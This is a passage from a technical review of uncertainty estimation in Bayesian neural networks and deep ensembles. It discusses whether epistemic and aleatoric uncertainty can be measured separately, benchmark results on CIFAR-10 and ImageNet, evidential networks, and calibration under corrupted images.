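Observing $Z$ reduces epistemic uncertainty about $Y$, on average, by the information $Z$ gives about the model $J$, minus the information it would give about $J$ to somebody who already knew $Y$. This difference can be negative, in which case epistemic uncertainty grows. Suppose $J$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips, and $Z$ is whether they match. Before $Z$ is observed, knowing $J$ doesn't help predict $Y$, so all the uncertainty about $Y$ is aleatoric. Once $Z is known, $J$ determines $Y$, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The mutual information between $J$ and $Y$ has risen from 0 to 0.693 nats, even though $Y$ is no easier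 to predict without knowing $J$. In a less artificial test with Gaussian processes, epistemic uncertainty at an input outside the training range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training examples went from 2 to 32.

One can object that few people mean the definition so literally. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's broader definition, for instance, covers the coin example. Young replies that researchers commonly rely on the literal version, for example when they validate an epistemic estimate by checking that it falls as the training set grows. A correct estimate would fail that check in the coin example. The result is a problem for this practice and for the narrow definition, but not for premise 1, because the exact uncertainty at $x = 1$ is high, as it should be.

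### What the disagreement in an ensemble measures

Young's other theorems concern premise 2. The first shows that disagreement between members shrinks to zero under three assumptions: the networks can represent the Bayesian model average, this average alone minimizes expected loss, and training reaches it from every random start if it runs long enough. All members then make the same prediction, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty is.

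The experiment used a noisy version of the coin example, in which the label at $x = 1$ matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The label has 0.693 nats of entropy, of which 0.325 would remain if we knew the bit, so the other 0.368 are epistemic. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks to predict this label from twelve coin flips observed at $x = 0$. The measured disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. Every network learned to predict about 50%, whereas an ensemble that represented the posterior would contain some networks that predict 10% and others that predict 90%.

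The networks learned this because each training example came from a new task with a new hidden bit. The training labels for $x = 1$ therefore covered both values of the bit, and 50% was the best answer on average. Models that learn from many related tasks and then adapt to a new one are trained in a similar way. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset, in which the hidden bit has one value and no example comes from $x = 1$. The loss then does not determine the prediction at $x = 1$, and the theorem does not apply.

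The second theorem is closer to that situation, but it covers only noise-free linear models with more weights than training examples. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with the label 2. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 2 and leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value. At the new input $(1, 3)$, ensemble members predict $2 + 3w_2$. If the starting values have variance $\alpha^2$, these predictions have variance $9\alpha^2$. For a Bayesian whose prior on each weight has variance $\tau^2$, the correct variance is $9\tau^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the ensemble's variance is 0.09 instead of 9.

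Young infers that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. This is right about the size of the estimate, but in the linear model the ensemble's variance differs from the correct variance by the same factor, $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, at every input. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain, and AUROC depends only on that ranking.

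Based on the linear model, a possible repair is to draw the starting weights from the prior, so that $\alpha = \tau$. With noisy data, training must also regularize each network toward its own starting weights. Ordinary weight decay would instead pull $w_2$ to zero in every member of the example ensemble, eliminating their disagreement. Deep networks have many solutions even with weight decay, so some disagreement usually remains. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two theorems, and neither theorem predicts how much the members will disagree.

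### Larger networks and unused weights

Experiments on real images also suggest that the size of an ensemble's disagreement is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Fellaji and Pennerath found too little epistemic uncertainty in large networks trained on few images. They had expected it to fall with more training data and rise with more weights. On MNIST, it fell with more data but also fell as the networks grew. In ensembles of ten larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, it rose with the amount of data up to about a thousand images, then began to fall. Below that number, it was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so it could not have helped detect errors.

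The larger networks were not less accurate, so poor fitting does not explain the pattern. Small networks trained on many images, however, had lower epistemic uncertainty on pictures of house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 photographs they had learned from. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain this. They tested only ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, so their results do not show whether the exact posterior would behave the same way.

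The expectation that epistemic uncertainty should grow with model size is also questionable. As a BNN with a suitable prior becomes wider, its function-space prior approaches that of a fixed Gaussian process, so its uncertainty about predictions does not grow without limit. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows more directly that extra weights can add uncertainty about the weights without adding any about the predictions.

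One reason is that swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Five different units have 120 equivalent orderings, which no amount of data can distinguish. Another reason is that, in a network with more units than it needs, several units can together compute what one could compute alone. Suppose the correct function is $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$, which needs one unit, but the network has two. For any share $c$ between 0 and 1, the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights can both be $3\sqrt{c}$, and the second's can both be $3\sqrt{1-c}$. For positive $x$, the units then contribute $9cx$ and $9(1-c)x$, which add up to $9x$. The squared weights add up to 18 whatever the value of $c$, so weight decay penalises every share equally.

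Rügamer proves that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the posterior over such shares stays spread out even with unlimited data. In a network with five inputs, for example, the share between two units has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The variance of the predictions still goes to zero. In experiments with 64 to 16,384 training examples, the predictive variance shrank as expected, while the variance of the weights stayed about the same. The proof assumes that the network can represent the correct function, and it doesn't cover deeper networks, although they contain the same kinds of redundancy.

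This weakens Wilson and Izmailov's argument that we should expect disagreement on unfamiliar inputs because the data leave many weights undetermined. Some weight settings that fit the data equally well represent the same function with its units reordered or divided, so they agree even on unfamiliar inputs. The number of weights and the width of their posterior therefore don't show how uncertain a network's predictions are. Measuring that uncertainty requires comparing the predictions themselves, as mutual information does.

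## Can the two kinds of uncertainty be measured separately?

The third premise of the argument for BNNs is that ordinary noise does not affect the epistemic estimate. If it does, a hospital may refer blurred X-rays to a radiologist in vain and miss unfamiliar ones because they are blurred. Researchers call two estimates disentangled if each responds to only one kind of uncertainty. The standard formulas produce two estimates but do not guarantee that they are disentangled.

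### A ceiling on the total

The entropy of a prediction over two labels cannot exceed 0.693 nats. The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to this entropy, so when one is near the limit, the other must be small. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make this point about a model that has not yet seen any data. Ideally, its total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum, but then the aleatoric part would have to be zero, even if the labels are noisy. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, stress the reverse, that an input with the maximum aleatoric estimate always gets an epistemic estimate of zero.

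Suppose that, for an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, one weight setting predicts a 90% chance that the patient has pneumonia and another predicts 10%. Now suppose that the person who records the diagnoses gets a quarter of them wrong, and that both settings have learned this error rate. A 90% chance of pneumonia then becomes a 70% chance of a pneumonia label, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

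| Recording errors | Probabilities of a pneumonia label | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 25% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 37.5% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |

The two settings disagree equally strongly about the disease in every row, yet the epistemic part falls to zero. The formula is correct, because it measures how much knowing the right weights would help to predict the recorded label, and knowing them doesn't help when that label is a coin flip. But a hospital that uses the epistemic part to find unfamiliar images would miss this image.

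De Jong and colleagues show the same effect in a small dropout network. They trained it on points whose labels were nearly certain on the left and very noisy on the right. The epistemic estimate was high beyond the left edge of the data but not beyond the right edge, although neither region contained training data.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to Wimmer and colleagues' criticism by measuring uncertainty for each label separately. But replacing entropy with variance would not remove the ceiling. The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.25. This total splits into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic in the first row of the table, and 0.24 and 0.01 in the third. Numerical outcomes such as lung capacity have no such ceiling, so a large value for one part need not limit the other.

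Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information can change when all the predictions move by the same amount. Predicted probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give an epistemic estimate of 0.020 nats, while 0.75 and 0.95 give 0.042, although both pairs are 20 percentage points apart. This behaviour is easier to defend, because going from 0.75 to 0.95 multiplies the odds by more than six, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies them by only 2.25. Still, it is another way that an input's noise level affects its epistemic estimate.

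### Changing the amount of data and noise

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty respond to the right causes. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave the true noise unchanged. The epistemic estimates generally fell as data increased, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimates also started high and fell. In those cases, a user with a small dataset would have overestimated the label noise.

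They then made the data noisier, for example by shrinking handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose and the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. This is only weak evidence for the third premise, because the epistemic estimates were also low for most models trained on very little data, when they should have been high. They may have stayed low under noise simply because they were low under all conditions.

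In a third test, they trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. The uncertainty about a near-square should be mostly aleatoric. This was roughly true of a deep ensemble, but with a Laplace approximation, most of the added uncertainty was epistemic. For irregular polygons, which neither model had seen in training, almost only the epistemic part rose with the Laplace approximation, while both parts rose with the ensemble. The same formula split the uncertainty about the same images differently depending on how the researchers approximated the posterior.

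### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the largest test of this kind. It tests nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, Laplace approximations and several methods that need only one network. It also tests eighteen of them on ImageNet, where the other one ran out of memory.

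Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For each method, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. With correlations this high, a hospital that referred the images with the highest epistemic estimates would refer mostly the same images if it used the aleatoric estimates instead.

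The correlations were similar under a second formula, based on a generalised bias-variance decomposition. Corrupting the images should add epistemic uncertainty, but it lowered the correlations only slightly on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the method with the least correlated estimates produced more correlated ones when the images were corrupted.

Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is legitimate. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a network has less data about them and should have more of both kinds of uncertainty. To estimate how much of the correlation this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues collected the labels that several people gave each image, used the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and compared it with each method's epistemic estimate. The rank correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, and they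 attribute the rest of the observed correlation to the formulas.

The 0.45 is hard to interpret, though. Even estimates chosen for their ability to predict the annotators' disagreement mostly had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it, so an epistemic estimate at 0.45 tracks the disagreement about as well as the best aleatoric ones. The two kinds of uncertainty could coincide on ImageNet, or noise could have contaminated the epistemic estimate. Disagreement among a few annotators is also an imprecise measure of ambiguity, which lowers any correlation with it. The gap between 0.45 and 0.78 probably overstates how much of the correlation comes from the formulas.

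Mucsányi and colleagues found one pair of estimates that were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The aleatoric estimate was the entropy of an ordinary point-estimate network's predictions. The epistemic estimate was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the average representation of each class, scaled by how much the representations vary. Neither estimate requires a posterior over the weights. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that combining specialised estimates like these is more promising than splitting one distribution of predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

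### Detecting corrupted images

To test the epistemic estimates, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted ones and measured how well each score separated the two. The corruptions, such as blur and noise, come in five levels of severity, and the test used level two, which reduced accuracy by 27%.

The Mahalanobis score did best, but it had an unfair advantage because its detector was the only one fitted using corrupted images of this severity. It did worse than ensembles at level three and worse than the point-estimate baseline at levels four and five. The low correlation of 0.15 therefore came from a detector specialised in one kind of shift, which limits its use for unanticipated shifts.

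The split did not help with this task either. The aleatoric estimates almost always detected corrupted images better than the epistemic ones. Among the methods that produce a distribution over predictions, a shallow ensemble, whose members share all but their final layers, performed best when the researchers chose its most effective score. It did no better than the baseline when they used the parts that the entropy formula prescribes.

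Corrupted images may be a poor test of whether the two kinds of uncertainty are separate, because blur can make an image both unfamiliar and hard to label, so a rise in the aleatoric estimate may be correct. De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving one class out of the training data and treating its images as unfamiliar. Even so, the aleatoric estimate from deep ensembles detected these images about as well as the epistemic one, with an average AUROC over four datasets of 0.743 against 0.741. With Monte Carlo dropout, the aleatoric estimate did better, at 0.717 against 0.649.

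### Abstention and growing corruption

Many applications need only a single score that is high when a prediction is likely to be wrong. On clean ImageNet images, most methods had an AUROC for detecting wrong predictions within 0.014 of the point-estimate baseline. Mucsányi and colleagues also had each method abstain on a growing share of the images it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining images. All methods except the Mahalanobis score averaged above 0.91, and only a few beat the baseline.

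As the corruption of ImageNet images increased to level five, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. Abstaining also improved accuracy by more than on clean images, partly because there were more errors to remove. Calibration also held up at the mildest level of corruption. This is good evidence that uncertainty can still identify likely errors under shift. But it does not favour BNNs, because the ordinary point-estimate network showed the same pattern, as did every other method except the Mahalanobis score.

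On CIFAR-10, error detection and calibration deteriorated along with accuracy. The methods also ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.5 or lower on nine of thirteen measures. For predicting annotators' disagreement, the correlation was 0.08, so a method's rank on CIFAR-10 was almost useless for predicting its rank on ImageNet.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that corrupted images are less foreign to a network trained on ImageNet because ImageNet covers such a wide range of photographs. They also note that the multiple labels for the two datasets came from different procedures. De Jong and colleagues add that the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch. Many papers on uncertainty rely on CIFAR-10, and whatever the reason for the difference, their conclusions may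 not hold for larger datasets.

### Does a high correlation prove failure?

De Jong and colleagues argue that it does not. If noisy images also tend to be unfamiliar, two perfect estimates will correlate, and so will two copies of the same useless one. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these cases. They propose two requirements instead:

- Consistency means that each estimate rises and falls with its own kind of uncertainty.
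- Orthogonality means that neither estimate responds to the other kind, beyond any correlation between the true uncertainties.

Consistency is not enough to show that a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because total uncertainty rises with both. A method that reported the total as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate would still be consistent.

Mucsányi and colleagues define disentanglement in nearly the same way as De Jong and colleagues, and they allow for some legitimate correlation. The two groups disagree mostly about how to test for it. De Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty at a time and tracked both estimates. In one experiment, they trained networks on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic uncertainty. They made more passes through the smaller datasets to avoid underfitting. In the other, they replaced 0% to 100% of the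 training labels with random ones, which should change mainly the aleatoric uncertainty.

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so the network's error rate stands in for them. In the first experiment, changes in the error rate represent epistemic uncertainty $U_e$, and in the second they represent aleatoric uncertainty $U_a$. Writing $u_e$ and $u_a$ for the estimates and $\rho$ for the correlation, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is

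$$\mathrm{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a, U_a) - 1| + |\rho(u_e, U_e) - 1| + |\rho(u_a, U_e)| + |\rho(u_e, U_a)|\Big)$$

The first two terms measure failures of consistency, and the last two measure failures of orthogonality. A score of zero is perfect. The table gives the four correlations for deep ensembles with the entropy formula, using absolute values where the ideal correlation is zero.

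| Training data | $u_e$ with less data (ideal 1) | $u_a$ with less data (ideal 0) | $u_a$ with more label noise (ideal 1) | $u_e$ with more label noise (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signals | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Wine measurements | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

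The ensembles passed the consistency test on every dataset, but their aleatoric estimates always failed the orthogonality test because they changed with the amount of data. On ImageNet, however, the epistemic estimate hardly correlated with label noise, so it passed both tests. This result is the best evidence for the third premise, which concerns exactly this combination.

The evidence is thin, however. The ImageNet result comes from a single run with three networks and four noise levels, from 0% to 75%. With so few points, an estimate that rises and then falls can also produce a correlation near zero. The result also depended on the formula, since two other measures of disagreement, applied to the same ensemble, had correlations of 0.64 and 0.69 with label noise. The entropy formula's advantage may come partly from its ceiling, which lowers the epistemic part as noise increases and could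 offset a real rise.

Kendall and Gal designed a method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty by adding noise to the logits, but it did worse than the entropy formula. Both of its estimates rose as label noise increased on CIFAR-10, and the correlation between its epistemic estimate and label noise ranged from 0.73 to 0.996, depending on the posterior approximation.

### Averages and single images

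De Jong and colleagues averaged each estimate over a whole test set, and they acknowledge that success at this level does not guarantee success on single images. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the estimates image by image, so both results can be true. For example, when a hospital's labels become noisier, an ensemble's average epistemic estimate may stay the same, while the images with the highest epistemic estimates are still mostly the ones with the highest aleatoric estimates. A hospital that uses the estimates to decide which patients to refer needs them to be separate for single images.

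Starting from pretrained weights also affects how well the two uncertainties can be separated. When De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, the epistemic estimates were very small, and both correlations that should have been zero were above 0.9. The UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Pretraining may partly explain Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet results, but their CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and the two estimates were even more strongly correlated in those networks.

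The studies also disagree about how the aleatoric estimate changes as the dataset grows. It mostly fell in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, a deep ensemble's estimate fell from 0.235 with 10% of CIFAR-10 to 0.084 with all of it. But the estimate rose in most of de Jong and colleagues' experiments. The length of training may explain the difference. As with the variance output for numerical predictions, underfitting a small dataset raises the aleatoric estimate and memorising it lowers the estimate, however noisy the labels are.

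Noisier training data should increase epistemic uncertainty to some extent, as the earlier linear regression showed, so an exact Bayesian model would fail a label-noise test that requires no response at all. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, accept that noise and scarce data both contribute to epistemic uncertainty. They adapt two classical estimators to show which is responsible at a given input, so that a user can decide whether to collect more examples or cleaner labels.

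*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for simulating aleatoric uncertainty with random label flips, because a simple hand-coded rule could represent such noise perfectly. The same objection applies to uniform shuffling of labels. Real ambiguity varies from image to image, and a network has to learn which images are ambiguous.

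### Comparing estimates with a known answer

These difficulties arise because nobody knows the true uncertainties of a real dataset. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) constructed datasets whose true uncertainties are known. They took the inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and generated numerical outcomes from a known prior over functions, with known noise. They could then compute the correct posterior and compare it with the estimates of 17 methods.

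The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so even perfect estimates would have been moderately correlated. The correlation between the estimates was 0.36 for deep ensembles, 0.40 for Laplace approximations, 0.50 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.57 for SWAG. On this evidence, entanglement is much less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues found. But these were regression tasks, where total uncertainty has no upper limit that would force one part down as the other rises, so the finding may not hold for classification.

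Estimates can also be well separated but inaccurate. Across methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, one of them on top of a neural network constrained to keep different inputs apart in its internal representation.

For their main comparison, Wizgall and colleagues used a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty, which includes the error of the prediction itself:

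$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

Here, $f$ is a function drawn from the correct posterior, $\bar f(x)$ is the average of these functions at $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the network's prediction. Suppose the functions that fit the data predict an average lung capacity of 4 litres for a patient, with a variance of 0.2, but the network predicts 5 litres. The epistemic uncertainty is then $0.2 + (5 - 4)^2 = 1.2$. A BNN that reports the variance of its own predictions may estimate the 0.2 correctly and still leave out the squared difference of 1. Every method tracked the posterior variance more closely than this broader quantity, and under the broader definition their two estimates were more entangled than they should have been.

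The same study casts doubt on whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good test of epistemic estimates. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used their epistemic estimates to detect red ones. The methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty most accurately also detected red wines best. But when the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the methods' ranking at detection no longer matched their ranking for accuracy. Deep ensembles detected red wines best in this comparison, with an AUROC of only 0.67. The aleatoric estimates' success at detecting corrupted images therefore does not by itself show that the epistemic estimates were wrong.

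### Networks that output the split directly

Evidential networks estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass, without a posterior over weights. They output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities, instead of one probability per label. With two labels, it has two parameters that act roughly like counts of past cases. If the parameters are 50 and 50, the distribution is concentrated around a pneumonia probability close to 50%, so almost all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they are 1 and 1, every probability is equally plausible. The average is 50% in both cases, but the mutual information is about 0.005 nats in the first and 0.193 in the second.

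The difficulty is how to train the network to output the right spread. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of image have pneumonia. A natural loss draws a probability $\theta$ from the network's distribution and averages the log loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[-0.7\log\theta - 0.3\log(1-\theta)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is smallest at $\theta = 0.7$, so the network minimises the average by putting all its probability there. Its epistemic uncertainty is then zero, whether it was trained on ten such patients or ten thousand. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in 2022 that losses of this kind do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

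Evidential methods counteract this with a penalty that keeps the distribution wide, but its strength then affects how uncertain the network is. For one evidential method, Mucsányi and colleagues set the maximum strength to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet, because a stronger penalty prevented the network from learning. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between this method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates reached 0.9993. An evidential network was among the two least accurate methods in Wizgall and colleagues' comparison.

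Evidential networks detected their own errors on ImageNet considerably better than the other methods, but they also made more errors. The advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy.

### Newer estimators

Several methods from 2026 try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by giving each its own source of information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble for the epistemic part and a separately learned measure of ambiguity for the aleatoric part. The epistemic part correlated with prediction errors, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because noise also causes errors. The aleatoric part correlated with disagreement among human annotators, but only on datasets that include such disagreement, which most do not.

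*CUPID* (2026) adds a branch to an existing network to predict the variance of the outcome. The branch is trained by maximum likelihood, so, like Kendall and Gal's variance output, it cannot distinguish noise from other errors.

*JUCAL* (2026) uses two constants to adjust a trained ensemble's uncertainty, one mainly for epistemic uncertainty and the other mainly for aleatoric. According to the paper, no calibration method can adjust either kind in complete isolation. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) proposes another measure and tests it on artificial data with three classes. In one test, total entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99 of its maximum while the true noise stayed constant. The new measure showed that this rise was epistemic, which total entropy alone cannot show. None of these results shows that an estimator can separate the two kinds of uncertainty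 on individual images in a large, realistic dataset.

### Replacing the two categories

Some researchers think the categories themselves are the problem. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose uncertainty exists for tasks as different as detecting errors, abstaining and finding ambiguous images. They recommend defining the task precisely and choosing an estimate that does well on it, whatever it is called. Their benchmark supports this, because no method was best at every task. The drawback is that one has to know the task in advance. The Mahalanobis score, for example, did poorly on corruptions stronger than those it was designed for.

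Experts also define the two kinds of uncertainty differently, as de Jong and colleagues note, citing a 2025 position paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that common definitions contradict each other, and that two numbers are too few for language models that talk with a user. A vague question, for example, creates uncertainty that fits neither category well and that the model can remove by asking what the user meant. They propose studying such missing information directly, along with follow-up questions and ways of expressing uncertainty in words.

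Bickford Smith and colleagues think researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more quantities than two words can distinguish. Young's conflict between the definition of epistemic uncertainty and its usual measure is one example. Their alternative defines uncertainty through the decision at hand, as the expected cost of the best available action. With the costs $C(a, y)$ from before, this is

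$$\min_a \sum_y C(a, y)\, p(y \mid x, D)$$

If the action is to state probabilities and they are scored by log loss, the uncertainty is the entropy. If the action is to state a number and it is scored by squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. One then asks how much a particular piece of information is expected to reduce the uncertainty, rather than how much of it is epistemic.

The answer can differ greatly from the mutual information. For the two weight settings that give pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.368 nats. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, the best action has an expected cost of 0.5, and learning which setting is right would reduce it to 0.1. But if, as before, leaving pneumonia untreated costs ten times as much as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the probability is above about 9%. Both settings give probabilities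 above that, so learning which one is right would not change the decision or reduce the expected cost, even though the epistemic part is the same.

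## Do practical Bayesian methods stay more accurate and better calibrated under shift?

Even when a BNN cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, averaging over weight settings might improve its predictions on shifted data. Since 2019, several research groups have compared approximate Bayesian methods and deep ensembles with point-estimate networks on corrupted images, photographs from new places, unfamiliar exam subjects and other shifts. Ensembles usually did better than single networks, except when their members started from the same pretrained language model. Results for the other methods were more mixed.

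Averaging predictions over several weight settings can improve accuracy and calibration because it cancels out some errors and lowers confidence where the settings disagree. Many Bayesian methods also regularise the network by adding noise to the weights during training, which may lead to settings that would predict better even without averaging. An ensemble can do better because it has more weights than a single network. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can help only if a method uses the separation to adjust its predictions.

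### Increasingly corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven methods on images, text and advertising data. For the main image tests, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur or added fog, at five levels of severity. The distortions don't change the correct labels, so this is covariate shift.

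One of the seven methods, temperature scaling, needs no posterior. Ovadia and colleagues chose its temperature using held-out, unshifted data. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over all corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
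| The same with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose sharply as the corruption grew. A constant that corrects slight overconfidence on familiar images is too small to correct severe overconfidence. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

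Ensembles were the most accurate method on corrupted images and the best calibrated under strong corruption. On the advertising data, however, their median ECE was 0.100, about the same as the ordinary network's and worse than dropout's 0.085. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary handwritten digits but gave the best probabilities when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted sideways. This advantage did not hold on larger tasks, and Ovadia and colleagues could not get the method to work well on ImageNet.

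They concluded that methods that account for epistemic uncertainty do much better than temperature scaling as the shift increases. But the last-layer methods also account for it and were no better calibrated than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, so representing some uncertainty about the weights is evidently not enough to improve calibration under shift.

Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks to test whether the ensembles did better because of their size. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption, which is evidence against that explanation. But doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. The researchers also did not match the wider network's accuracy to the ensemble's. Five members gave most of the ensemble's benefit.

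### When confidence starts out too low

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with newer methods and recorded whether each one was overconfident or underconfident. Their signed version of the ECE equals accuracy minus average confidence, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the average confidence. In the table, all numbers are percentages, and "corrupted" means the highest severity level.

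| Method | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Confidence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 92.5 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 90.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 94.1 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8 | 94.4 | 58.4 | 85.2 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0 | 84.1 | 72.8 | 64.6 |

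On corrupted images, the point-estimate network's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points, but its confidence fell by only 6. The deep ensemble's accuracy fell by 21 points and its confidence by 13. It was still overconfident, but much less so. Dropout also improved calibration, but its accuracy on corrupted images was 6 points lower than the point-estimate network's. Mean-field variational inference was less accurate and more overconfident than the point-estimate network under corruption.

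SWAG was almost perfectly calibrated on the corrupted images, partly because it was underconfident on clean ones. Its accuracy fell faster than its confidence as corruption increased, so the two were nearly equal at the highest severity. The ensemble of SWAG models was underconfident at every level. A method can therefore have a low ECE at one level of corruption without responding correctly to shift.

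SWAG's confidence fell by 17 points, which matched its drop in accuracy much more closely than the ordinary network's confidence matched its own, but averaging may not be the only reason. Probabilities near 1 hardly change when the logits do. With two classes, if the gap between the logits falls from 6 to 4, confidence falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If we first divide the logits by two, the gap falls from 3 to 2, and confidence falls from 95.3% to 88.1%. So anything that lowers confidence on clean images can make confidence more sensitive to corruption, even with a single network.

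Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of the posterior, as estimated by HMC. The closest match came from an ensemble of models trained with iVON, a form of mean-field variational inference that uses the curvature of the loss. But this ensemble was less accurate than a single ordinary network, both on clean images (88.1% against 92.5%) and on the most corrupted ones (65.7% against 68.9%).

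### Shifts that arise in practice

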